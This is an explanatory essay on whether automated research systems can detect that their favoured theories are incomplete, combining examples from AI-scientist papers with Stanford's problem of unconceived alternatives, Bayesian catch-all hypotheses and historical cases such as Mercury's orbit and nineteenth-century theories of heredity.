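# Can automated research systems recognize that their best theories are incomplete?

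## What it means for a theory to be incomplete, and for a system to know it

An automated research system is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, chooses experiments or analyses, and revises its conclusions with little human direction. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Ross King and colleagues built an early example called Adam, a laboratory robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Many of its successors run on large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, which can also write code and operate tools.

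In any field, an automated research system finishes with a theory it ranks above the others it considered. That theory can fit every measurement so far and still leave something out. Whether the system can notice the omission depends on what is missing and where anyone has measured.

### The research loop

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, June 2026) presents AutoCog, a system that makes each step of the loop explicit. AutoCog studies how people choose between two products when several experts of differing reliability have rated both. The researchers supply the task, the range of permitted experiments, the inputs and outputs any model must have, and two starting theories. AI agents (language models that act in steps, using tools and reading the results) do the rest. One agent designs an experiment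 on which the two theories disagree. The system collects choices from people online and compares them with the choices each theory generates. Another agent diagnoses what went wrong, and a third rewrites the weaker theory as a new program, after which the cycle repeats.

In one trial the researchers simulated the participants, so the researchers knew which strategy produced the choices. The simulated people weighted each rating by the expert's reliability and added up the weighted ratings. AutoCog started with two other theories. In "take the best", people follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product. In "tallying", they count favorable ratings and ignore reliability. The choices fell between the two theories' predictions. The diagnosing agent concluded that people must be using both the number of ratings and their reliability, and the revising agent replaced "take the best" with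 the weighted sum.

Many systems also fit their theories, adjusting the numbers inside a theory until its predictions match the data as closely as possible. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic yeast laboratory that does this on a large scale. Its software searched a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns, fitted a regression linking those patterns to amino-acid measurements, and used the results to generate 1,933 hypotheses. Language-model agents designed the tests and robots grew the cells. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and files, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. Of the nine hypotheses in the published results, three correctly predicted whether a nutrient would raise or lower the yeast's resistance to a stress, three got the direction wrong, and tests of the other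 three showed no clear effect. Data from one of the wrong predictions suggested a new hypothesis, that the compound aminoadipate protects yeast against formic acid, and this one held up.

The loop also needs a rule for when to stop. AutoCog ran for five cycles in its first study with human participants. The biomedical agent in *OpenScientist* runs ten by default, and the user can ask for more. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) uses a different rule. Its agent keeps a register of hypotheses, each with a probability. The agent may mark a hypothesis "supported" at 0.8 or above and "refuted" at 0.2 or below, and it should leave none open except those it shelves with a stated reason. Neither rule includes a check on whether the list of hypotheses was long enough.

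People still set the limits within which these systems work. On King's scale of scientific autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5, a system is at level 3 if it uses each result to choose its next experiment but humans chose the question and the set of possible experiments. Creating new concepts and methods is at level 5. OpenAI also places its own agents below its eventual goal. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

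### Four ways for a theory to be incomplete

Planetary orbits supply an example of each. The mildest case is a wrong parameter value. An astronomer whose figure for Jupiter's mass is slightly off will mispredict Saturn's path, and can fix the error by fitting the mass better. A theory can also lack a mechanism. By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from its computed orbit in a way that the known planets could not explain. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. The discovery left Newton's law of gravitation unchanged, but that law has a limited range. It is accurate where gravity is weak and speeds are low, and increasingly wrong elsewhere. General relativity describes gravity outside that range using a concept missing from Newton's theory, curved spacetime, which cannot be expressed by choosing new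 masses or adding planets.

Data that reveal a gap in a theory do not show what kind of gap it is. Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. Le Verrier, who had correctly predicted Neptune from a similar discrepancy, proposed another unseen planet to explain it. Nobody found one, and in 1915 Einstein's theory accounted for the discrepancy.

The kind of gap a theory has also depends on the hypothesis space, the set of all theories a system can currently state and compare. In its work with human participants, AutoCog arrived at a theory in which people distort the stated reliabilities, raising each to a power that varies from person to person. Neither starting theory contained such a distortion, so it was a missing mechanism. But a power near 0 reproduces tallying, a power of 1 gives the weighted sum, and a large power gives "take the best", so once the system has this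 theory, it can choose between these rival theories by choosing the power.

Other gaps lie outside what AutoCog can express. King states the general point: "A scientist can discover only what its language enables it to represent." AutoCog's models must output the probabilities of choices, so they cannot express a theory about how long people hesitate, however much data comes in.

### A gap that the data barely show

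Suppose the true law for some quantity y is y = 100x/(100 + x). Curves like this describe saturation, where a response grows with the dose at first and then levels off, here toward 100. Suppose also that a system has proposed the simpler law y = x. The two laws differ by x²/(100 + x), which is tiny when x is small but becomes very large as x grows.

| x | Simple law, y = x | True value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
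| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.76 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 90.9 | 909 |

Suppose each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the system measures once at each whole number from 1 to 10. Even if someone gives the system both laws, the data typically favor the true one by only about 3 to 1, and in nearly one data set out of four they favor the wrong one.

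The error is harder to detect if the system can adjust the slope of its line, as most fitting procedures would. The best slope is about 0.93, and the adjusted line stays within 0.19 of the true curve at all ten points. The system would need more than 300 measurements in this range before the remaining curvature stood out from the noise by two standard deviations. The slightly wrong slope hides the missing mechanism. But a single measurement at x = 100 would expose it, because the adjusted line predicts about 93 there and the true value is 50.

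(The simple law is also perfectly serviceable for x up to 10. That matters below.)

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probabilities of theories. The prior is the probability a theory has before the new data. The likelihood is the probability of those data if the theory were true. Multiply the two for each theory, divide by the total over all theories, and the result is the posterior, the probability after the data:

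P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) / P(data)

Suppose the system starts 90% confident in y = x and 10% confident in the leveling-off law, and the ten measurements are three times as probable under the leveling-off law. Multiplying each prior by its relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Dividing by that total gives posteriors of 0.75 for the straight line and 0.25 for the curve. The system still favors the wrong law, which is reasonable given the data it has seen. One reading near 50 at x = 100 would then reduce the line's probability to almost zero.

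That last step works only because the true law was on the list. The denominator sums over only the listed theories, so their posteriors always add up to 1, even when all of them are wrong. If the list contains two theories that both predict 100 at x = 100, a reading of 50 is extremely and equally improbable under both, so the posteriors do not change.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe two standard measures of surprise that give very different results in this case. Bayesian surprise measures the change from prior to posterior, which is zero here. Shannon's surprisal measures how improbable the data were under the current model, and it is very large here. A system that tracked only changes in its beliefs would therefore miss its most important reading.

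### Knowing that, knowing where, knowing what instead

A system can "know" that its theory is incomplete in a very thin sense, because most theories are. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that today's theories probably have serious rivals nobody has thought of. Designers can build this assumption into a system. The method in *BRAPO* (2026), in which a language model searches for better programs, reserves some probability for hypotheses that it has not yet stated. The reserve's forecast covers a wider range of outcomes than all the stated forecasts, so a result that every listed hypothesis rules out can still receive some probability. In the example above, Bayes' rule would move nearly all the weight to such a reserve after the reading of 50. Before that reading, the reserve does not indicate that the system should look at x = 100.

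To detect where a theory fails, a system needs a specific observation, made under known conditions, that differs from the prediction by more than noise can explain. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) treats this as a separate task. One part of the system reassesses the hypotheses it has already explored. Another part uses the observations that conflict with them as pointers to unexplored hypotheses, and these shape the system's next proposals and experiments. Even a clear conflict needs interpreting. King lists the ability to "distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment" among the things more autonomous systems will need. For example, a sensor that cannot register much above 90 would make a true straight line look rather like the curve in the table.

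Finding a replacement for a theory can take much longer than recognizing that the theory is incomplete. Le Verrier reported the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and 56 years passed before anyone had a theory that explained it. The alternative can also come first. A chemist might suggest a leveling-off law before seeing any data, because so many processes level off. The chemist would then know where to measure, which makes it easier to detect that the current theory is incomplete.

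### Two opposite errors

Premature closure means ending an inquiry, or calling a question settled, before considering a better answer. For example, a system might measure only up to x = 10 and announce y = x as the law for all x. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a milder, related error in its pilot runs, where agents committed to an approach too quickly. The study therefore required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing its paper, though a second agent could waive the rule.

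The opposite error is blanket scepticism, which means treating every theory as too doubtful to use or report because something might be missing. A system that always answered "this theory is probably incomplete" would nearly always be right, but the answer would be useless. Someone who needs y at x = 7 should still use y = x, which is off by less than half a unit there, and doubting every theory equally doesn't help in choosing the next experiment.

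A system can avoid either error completely by always making the other, so a fair test has to count both. *ClosureBench* (2026) does this for a simpler problem, which is deciding whether absence from a source settles a question. For example, a train missing from a complete timetable does not run, but one missing from a partial timetable might. In three runs of one test, the model DeepSeek Pro never treated a partial source as complete, but it failed to draw the conclusion that a complete source allowed in about 14% of the relevant cases. DeepSeek Flash treated partial sources as complete about 30% of the time and failed to draw the allowed conclusion about 5% of the time. In *ClosureBench*, a model can tell from the information given whether a source is complete, but nobody can supply that information for a list of scientific theories.

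A checked mathematical proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers, so no later discovery can overturn it as long as the axioms are kept. An experiment, by contrast, tests a theory at finitely many points and with limited precision, so another theory, not yet proposed, could always match it at those points and differ elsewhere. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, also points out that checking a candidate in mathematics or program search takes almost no resources, while each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

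An empirical system therefore has to stop without a guarantee, but it can state what its evidence covers. Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent worked on three questions about which crystal structures certain compounds prefer, and finished with a rule for each, at probabilities of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90. The rules correctly predicted compounds that the agent had not examined when it formed them. But all the evidence came from one fixed simulation model of how atoms interact, and Takahara and Mizoguchi note that nobody has yet compared the rules with real materials. The probabilities therefore apply only to the simulation. Reporting the rules as facts about real crystals would be premature closure, but they are still worth reporting as a good account of the simulation.

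## Theories that past scientists did not think of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues from the history of science that today's theories probably have serious rivals nobody has thought of. He criticizes accepting a theory because its competitors have failed, a practice most scientists regard as sound. An automated research system that ranks a list of hypotheses and reports the top one does the same thing.

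### The argument, step by step

Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, reconstructs the argument in order to criticize it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists often infer a theory by elimination. They list the candidates, refute all but one (or make the others improbable), and accept the one that remains.
2. Elimination is reliable only if the list contained all the serious candidates.
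3. In the past, scientists repeatedly left serious candidates off the list. The evidence of the day supported the missing theories about as well as the accepted one, and later scientists adopted them.
4. So scientists today are probably leaving serious candidates off the list too.

In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speed of light in air and in water. Light should have been faster in water if it was a stream of particles and slower if it was a wave. It was slower, and many physicists took this as decisive evidence that light was a wave. The physicist Pierre Duhem objected that two hypotheses in physics, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry, do not cover every possibility: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Quantum theory, in which light is neither a classical particle nor a classical wave, later proved Duhem right. Kyle Stanford tells this story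 in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

Stanford applies the conclusion to fundamental theories about parts of nature that are hard to study because they are too small, distant, slow or far in the past. Stanford recommends using these theories to predict and intervene without believing they literally describe what is there.

People often confuse this argument with the older, more abstract worry that any finite set of measurements fits infinitely many theories. For example, the curve y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)...(x − 10) agrees with y = x at every whole number from 1 to 10, whatever the value of c. Philosophers have invented general recipes for rival theories of this kind, including "the accepted theory holds whenever anyone is looking, and some other law holds the rest of the time". Stanford thinks these show nothing about science in particular,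 because they work equally well against the belief that there is a table in the room, as Descartes's all-deceiving demon does.

The rival theories in Stanford's argument have to be ones that scientists would take seriously, and the evidence that they would is that scientists eventually did. Stanford argued in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* (2001) that these rivals don't have to match the accepted theory forever. It is enough that current evidence can't decide between them, and that whenever new evidence does, there is already another rival that no one has thought of.

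The argument also differs from the "pessimistic induction", which philosophers usually trace to a 1981 paper by Larry Laudan. Laudan listed theories that had succeeded in their day and were later abandoned, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, critics conclude from such lists that current theories will be abandoned too. A natural reply is that current theories have passed far more tests. Kyle Stanford's argument, however, is about whether current scientists are any better than past ones at thinking of possible theories, and better tests of the theories they have thought of do not show that they are.

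### Three theories of heredity

Stanford's main evidence comes from nineteenth-century biology. He expected missed alternatives to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics, and he chose a period recent enough that its biologists shared many of today's basic assumptions.

In his theory of pangenesis, published in 1868, Charles Darwin proposed that every cell of the body sheds tiny particles called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing, and collect in the reproductive cells, and they direct growth in the offspring. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, whose gemmules build them, and why traits can skip generations, since gemmules can lie dormant. It also explained how changes that a body acquires during life could be inherited, as Darwin believed they were, because altered cells would shed altered gemmules.

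It did not occur to Darwin that a parent's features might play no part in causing the child's. A father and daughter both have blue eyes because they carry copies of the same hereditary material, not because his eyes produce hers. Stanford's article *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* treats this "common cause" as the crucial missing idea, and Darwin failed to grasp it even when his cousin Francis Galton put forward a version of it. *Darwin on Variation and Heredity* (Winther 2000) helps explain why. Darwin held that new variation arises only when changed surroundings act on the body or the reproductive organs, and he saw heredity as part of how organisms develop, whereas later biologists saw it as the handing down of a material. On Darwin's view, the state of the parent's body has to reach the next generation somehow, so a theory that cut this link would have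 seemed to leave out what it was supposed to explain.

Galton had tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between differently colored rabbits, whose young came out unchanged. Darwin answered that he had never said the gemmules travelled in the blood. Galton's own theory called the whole stock of hereditary units in a fertilized egg the "stirp". It treated the units rather like seeds, each of which, once active, grows into its part of the body. Galton therefore missed two ideas that later genetics needed. One is that hereditary material can direct the building of an organ without turning into it. The other is that a unit's effect can depend on which other units are present, whereas a seed becomes its own kind of plant whatever is growing next to it.

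August Weismann wanted to know how one egg produces cells as different as nerve and muscle. He proposed that dividing cells share out the hereditary material unequally, so that each type of cell ends up with only its own instructions and uses them up as it follows them. He did not conceive of a process that could make cells different if every cell kept a complete copy of the instructions. Biologists now explain the differences by gene regulation, in which chemical signals switch on different genes in different cells.

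Darwin, Galton and Weismann each made an assumption that contradicted the theory they missed, so comparing more versions of their own theories, however carefully, would not have led them to it.

### Announcements that physics was nearly finished

Scientists can overlook a rival theory without declaring their subject complete. Some physicists came close to saying that physics was complete, although the best-known statements were originally milder than the versions that circulate.

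Albert Michelson made the most explicit claim that physics was nearly complete in 1894, at the dedication of a physics laboratory in Chicago. He warned first that it is never safe to rule out further marvels. But he thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established", and that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place of measurements, a remark he credited to an unnamed "eminent physicist".

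Max Planck recalled that in the 1870s his professor in Munich, Philipp von Jolly, advised him against theoretical physics. The biographical article *Max Planck* reports that Jolly called physics a "highly developed, nearly fully matured science", with the conservation of energy as its crowning achievement. The wording is Planck's, from a lecture he gave about half a century later. A blunter version, in which Jolly says that almost everything has been discovered and only a few holes remain, appears to be a later paraphrase.

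In a 1900 lecture, "Nineteenth Century Clouds over the Dynamical Theory of Heat and Light", Lord Kelvin said that two problems obscured the theory. Experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. And a standard rule for how energy divides among the motions of molecules gave the wrong heat capacities for gases. Kelvin is often quoted as announcing that same year that "there is nothing new to be discovered in physics now", but nobody has found this in anything he wrote, and it looks like a more absolute version of Michelson's speech.

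In his 1980 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", Stephen Hawking suggested that physicists might have a complete theory of the basic interactions by the end of the century. He also reminded the audience that physicists had thought themselves close before. In 2002 he said he had changed his mind about whether a final theory exists.

The original sources show that Kelvin knew where the theory failed, as did Michelson, whose 1887 experiment with Edward Morley had produced the ether problem. Neither man foresaw what kind of theory was missing. The ether problem led to relativity, and quantum theory explained the heat capacities. According to the Max Planck Society's *Max Planck und Albert Einstein*, physics seemed secure in the late nineteenth century even though nobody could give a conclusive account of heat radiation. When Planck found the formula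 for that radiation in 1900, he did not immediately realize what he had done, and Kragh, in *Max Planck*, calls him a revolutionary against his will.

A list of these remarks is weak evidence for Stanford's induction, though, because people remember them for having been wrong. An anatomist who said in 1900 that nobody would find another large bone in the human body would have been right, but nobody would quote the remark today. Anatomists could search the whole body, while physicists have no comparable way to search all the possible theories of light.

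### Neptune and Mercury

The two planetary discrepancies that Le Verrier studied show most clearly how hard it is to tell one kind of gap from another. Duhem explained this difficulty by arguing that no theory predicts anything alone. A predicted orbit follows from the law of gravity together with a list of the bodies in the solar system, their masses, and assumptions about the telescopes. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is wrong, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. The error was in the list of planets for Uranus, as Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently supposed, and in the law of gravity for Mercury.

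The point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun moves around the Sun faster than Newton's law predicts, by about 43 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Before 1915, astronomers tried to explain this in several ways. Le Verrier proposed a planet, Vulcan, that would have been very hard to observe because it was so close to the Sun. An amateur reported seeing such a planet cross the Sun's face in 1859, and astronomers searched for it for decades. Others proposed a cloud of dust near the Sun.

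Asaph Hall, in 1894, changed the law itself by a hair. In Newton's law gravity weakens as the distance to the power 2. If the power is 2 + d instead, with d very small, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit advances by about πd radians per revolution. Mercury goes around about 415 times in a century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds, or 0.00021 radians, requires

d ≈ 0.00021 / (415 × π) ≈ 0.00000016.

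Mercury's orbit fits a law in which gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. A system that could adjust the power, and had only Mercury's orbit to explain, would have found this value and reported success. But the same change would make the Moon's orbit turn too, and within ten years Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out.

Astronomers in 1859 could have stated any of these repairs, but not general relativity, which would have fitted that year's planetary data better than Newton's law did. General relativity is therefore a fair example of an unconceived alternative, and a better-supported one than any in the heredity cases. Le Verrier could not tell from the data for Uranus and Mercury which problem needed a new planet and which needed a new theory. Astronomers settled the matter for Uranus when they found Neptune by telescope near the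 predicted spot.

### Objections to the argument

Darwin's contemporaries wanted independent evidence for gemmules. Novick and Scholl, in *Presume It Not*, found from reviews of pangenesis that biologists did not accept the theory, though Darwin was privately sure of it. George Henry Lewes, a sympathetic reviewer, granted that it surpassed every earlier attempt but still called it "hypothetical throughout". The botanist Federico Delpino counted four separate unknowns, starting with whether gemmules existed. Both wanted what philosophers of the time called a *vera causa*, or true cause. Scientists must be able to show that such a cause exists and can produce the effect, on grounds other than how well it would explain things.

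Geneticists later met that standard. Around 1915 Calvin Bridges was studying fruit flies in which a gene for eye color seemed to be on the X chromosome. When a white-eyed mother mates with a red-eyed father, the daughters should have red eyes and the sons white. A few daughters had white eyes instead, and a few sons had red. Bridges proposed that the mother's two X chromosomes had sometimes failed to separate, leaving some eggs with both and some with neither. Under the microscope, the exceptional daughters did have an extra chromosome. The exceptional eggs came from the same parents as the normal ones and differed from them only in the X chromosome. This was in effect a controlled experiment, and it supported the chromosome theory whether or not anyone had a complete list of rival theories.

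The case for DNA developed more slowly. In 1944 Oswald Avery's group found that DNA extracted from one strain of bacteria could permanently transform another. Doubters suspected protein left over in the extract. By the mid-1950s the group had cut the protein to at most 0.02%, but one critic still suggested that the DNA was merely protecting a tiny amount of active protein. Novick and Scholl see this as progress, because the remaining alternatives were now contaminants and hidden intermediaries that experimenters knew how to look for. They think that scientists' imaginations have not improved since Darwin's day and that better instruments protect current biology. Their account of heredity is persuasive, though they acknowledge that one case can only be suggestive about other fields.

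Other critics object that three theories, all from the early days of one subject, are a small sample. These theories were also mainly attempts to explain known facts and had made few successful predictions, so their failure may be a poor guide to whether theories that have made many will fail too. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that nobody has defined precisely which alternatives count as relevant, so it is hard to count how often scientists miss them.

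Ruhmkorff makes a more damaging objection about how the cases were selected. Suppose scientists have accepted 100 theories, of which they still accept 60 and have rejected 40, and that 38 of the 40 were replaced by theories nobody had thought of when scientists accepted the originals. A historian who studies only rejected theories will find a missed alternative 95% of the time, whether the 60 surviving theories each have ten unconceived rivals or none. Stanford's cases do suggest that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives when there are some. But Ruhmkorff argues that this is no evidence that there usually are alternatives, just as being bad at noticing tigers is no evidence that tigers are usually around.

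Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that a scientific community can think of theories that its individual members miss. The three heredity theories appeared within about 25 years, when few people worked on the subject, and others supplied the missing ideas fairly soon. Stanford answered that the space of serious theories seems to have no clear boundary, so no finite search could inspire much confidence. He has since added that modern science has grown more conservative. Three historical cases cannot establish that the space is boundless, though it may well be.

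### Is most of science too recent to compare?

The philosopher Michael Devitt answered the pessimistic induction by pointing out that scientific methods keep improving. Ludwig Fahrbach tried to put numbers on a related idea. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, uses journal articles as a rough measure of scientific work. Their yearly number has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. With growth like that, the share of all articles ever published that date from the last n doubling times is

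share = 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

The last two doublings account for 75% of the work. By this reckoning, at least 80% of all scientific work up to about 2010 came after 1950, and at least 95% came after 1915. Every theory on Laudan's list was abandoned before 1915, during the first 5% of the work. Fahrbach then looked for comparable failures in the more recent work and found practically none among the most successful theories, such as evolution or the equivalence of mass and energy. Some less well-supported claims did fail. Among 49 highly cited clinical studies reporting that a treatment worked, later research contradicted 16% and found weaker effects than another 16% had reported.

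The formula gives the same answer at every date, which is a problem for Fahrbach. With a doubling time of 20 years, seven-eighths of all science is always less than 60 years old. A physicist in 1900 could have pointed this out and added that the ether theory had survived those 60 years. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, therefore argues that Fahrbach and Devitt tacitly claim a privileged position for the present.

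In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach replies that a person in 1900 could have made an argument of the same form, but without the same facts to support it. Evidence has since grown in amount, variety and precision. A 2005 test confirmed E = mc² to within 0.00004%, 55 times more accurately than the best earlier test. Most testing of accepted theories happens in passing, when scientists use a theory for something else and it works. The two sides dispute whether failures under the old, thinner evidence predict failures under the new, so assuming that today resembles 1900 begs the question. Fahrbach concedes that no accepted theory of evidence determines how much success is enough, and that the argument relies on intuition there. The argument also excludes fundamental physics, partly because quantum theory and relativity conflict.

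For the best-tested theories elsewhere, this is a strong case against wholesale replacement. But Fahrbach argues that these theories are approximately true, and an approximately true theory can still be incomplete. Fahrbach's first list of stable theories includes the claim that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases. The later paper adds a footnote about prions, misfolded proteins that cause rare brain diseases and can spread them without a microbe. The discovery of prions did not threaten the germ theory, but the theory had left something out. Similarly, DNA carries hereditary information, as Avery's group found, but biologists who took it to be the only carrier had to account for epigenetic marks, chemical tags that affect which genes are active and that organisms can sometimes pass on.

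### Whether the argument covers machines

Stanford suggested that failing to think of alternative theories might be a general property of human cognition. If that were the whole explanation, a machine that reasons differently might not share the limitation. But past scientists may also have missed theories because there are many serious ones and the available evidence distinguishes between few of them, in which case a machine would face the same difficulty.

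Some systems have limits that we can identify without an induction from history. Anyone who reads AutoCog's specification can see that the system cannot produce a theory of hesitation. Language-model agents are harder to assess. They are trained on far more than Darwin could read, and can connect fields that no one person knows. That would help with some missing ideas, such as the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann had worked out by 1854, five years before Le Verrier reported Mercury's discrepancy. It would help less where everyone who has written on a subject shares an assumption, as with heredity, because the model learns from what they wrote.

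Counting how often theories that machines have accepted later fall to rivals the machines had not listed would settle the question directly. There is hardly any record to count, because Adam dates from the 2000s and most current systems are a year or two old. The case for putting machines in the same class as Darwin therefore rests on analogy. The analogy is good when a system picks the best of a list of theories about something it cannot inspect. It is much weaker when the possibilities are few enough to check one by one, or when a robot can isolate a suspected cause and test it as cleanly as Bridges did with his flies.

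Fahrbach's original argument measures scientific work by the number of articles, which would stop being a good measure if machines produced research in bulk. Fahrbach put the total by 2010 at 60 to 80 million articles. If AI agents wrote another 80 million in a year, at least half of the combined total would date from that year, and every theory that lasted through it would have "survived" half of science. This would be true even if the agents had only reanalyzed old data and no theory had faced a new test. The later version of the argument holds up better because it also counts variety and precision. Brunnsåker and colleagues' robotic laboratory adds real evidence when it grows yeast under conditions nobody has tried, while a thousand more runs inside the fixed simulation that Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent used would add almost none about real crystals.

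Machine searches for rival theories raise a similar problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious rival to a theory exists, and that each search has a 10% chance of finding it if it does. If 50 independent searches find nothing, the probability of a rival drops to about 0.5%. Now suppose that all 50 searches are run by copies of one model, and that the model cannot think of 80% of the possible rivals. The same 50 failures then lower the probability only to about 44.5%, and a million more would not bring it below 44%. For different models trained largely on the same scientific literature, the figure would probably be between these two. A failed search would be stronger evidence against a rival if the same system, given only what Darwin knew, could come up with the theory that Darwin missed.

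## Giving probability to theories nobody has proposed

The probabilities of a set of theories should add up to 1 only if the set is complete. The statistician George Barnard made this point to Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a 1962 discussion that a statistics blog republished as Barnard's *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Barnard added that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data. The usual fix is to add a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true, which makes the list complete by definition. But Bayes' rule requires a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis, and both are hard to specify for the catch-all.

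### A likelihood that nobody can compute

Suppose a system gives theory A a prior of 0.6, theory B a prior of 0.3, and the catch-all the remaining 0.1. An experiment then produces a result that had a probability of 0.02 if A is true and 0.005 if B is true. Call its probability under the catch-all x. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.012, 0.0015 and 0.1x, so

P(catch-all | result) = 0.1x / (0.0135 + 0.1x).

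| x | Theory A | Theory B | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88.2% | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.015 | 80.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 18.9% | 2.4% | 78.7% |

Depending on x, the same result either almost rules out an unknown theory or makes one the best bet.

A physicist can calculate how probable a result is under the wave theory of light, because the theory has equations. The catch-all has none. Its likelihood is an average over every theory it contains:

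x = sum over unlisted theories H of P(result | H) × P(H | catch-all).

Some unproposed theories would make the result certain and others would make it impossible, but nobody knows what these theories are or how to weight them. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, the philosopher Wesley Salmon calls the likelihood of the result under these theories "totally intractable", because estimating it would be "an attempt to guess the future history of science".

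Designers can still choose a value by giving the catch-all a wide forecast, like the reserve in *BRAPO*. How much the choice matters depends on the size of the surprise. Suppose that every stated law predicts a reading of 100, with noise of 1 unit, and that a reserve with 10% of the prior spreads its forecast evenly between 0 and 200. A reading of 50 raises the reserve's posterior to nearly 100%, even if its forecast runs from 0 to 2,000. A reading of 96 raises it to 81% with the narrower forecast but only 29% with the wider one. Such a reserve detects gross failures well, but after a moderate surprise its posterior mostly reflects the designer's chosen range.

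### Keeping room for newcomers

The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, whom Salmon credits with the name "catch-all", recommended including the catch-all but giving it no numerical prior, as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) report in *New Theory about Old Evidence*. He wanted to stay open to theories that might turn up later. For theories that do turn up, Shimony defends a "tempering condition" in *Vindication*, which requires giving each seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough that it could still end up preferred to its rivals by the end of the investigation.

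Paul Teller objected that Shimony had not fully explained what "seriously proposed" means. Teller also thought that whether serious proposals tend to be closer to the truth than other hypotheses was a question of fact, so no principle of reasoning could settle it in advance. Shimony conceded that experience has to play a part. He suggested that a serious proposal is one made in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses before, which is roughly how working scientists already judge proposals.

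Automated research systems have had little time to build up that kind of record. Shimony's rule also works best when there are few proposals. If a program writes 1,000 competing hypotheses, it can't give each of them even 1%, because the priors would add up to 1,000%. Somebody has to decide which ones are serious, and a careless filter could remove the right theory, which would then be missing just as if it had never been on the list.

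Putting a number on the catch-all can also disadvantage later theories. The philosopher John Earman described each new theory as drawing its prior from the catch-all, and worried that later theories would get less and less. If the catch-all starts with 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001, roughly 500 times less, only because it was proposed later.

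### Comparing only the stated theories

Salmon's way out is to stop asking how probable a theory is and ask only how it compares with another one. Dividing Bayes' rule for A by Bayes' rule for B cancels the denominator, and the catch-all disappears with it:

P(A | result) / P(B | result) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(result | A) / P(result | B)] = 2 × 4 = 8.

The ratio is 8 in every row of the table above. Salmon thinks this is enough for science in practice, because he agrees with the historian Thomas Kuhn that scientists never completely abandon a theory until a rival is available to replace it.

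A system can use the ratio alone to choose which of two theories to work on next, but not to decide whether to stop. If A and B are the only theories on the list, A finishes at 0.89 and counts as supported under the thresholds of Takahara and Mizoguchi's agent (0.8 for supported, 0.2 for refuted). With the catch-all included and x at 0.5, A finishes at 0.19 and counts as refuted.

One of Salmon's examples shows how far the best stated theory can be from the truth. Galileo's observations of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system, in which everything circles the Earth. The Copernican system predicted that the stars would appear to shift over the year as the Earth moves, but nobody could see this shift. Copernicans could reply that the stars were too far away for it to be visible, but at the time that looked like an excuse. Tycho Brahe's system fitted both observations by having the Sun circle the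 Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Salmon considers it clearly the best available theory until Newton, and an astronomer who compared the three systems fairly would have chosen it, even though it wrongly has the Earth standing still.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen made this into a general objection in 1989. Scientists often conclude that a theory is probably true because it explains the evidence better than its competitors do, a pattern philosophers call inference to the best explanation. But the only explanations they can compare are "the ones we have actually come up with" (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997, *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*), so the winner may be the best of a bad lot. To infer that it is probably true, scientists must also believe that the true explanation is probably among those they compared.

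In the numerical example, theory A has a probability above one half only if x is below 0.105. So anyone who believes A on this evidence is committed to x being below 0.105, even if they have never thought about it.

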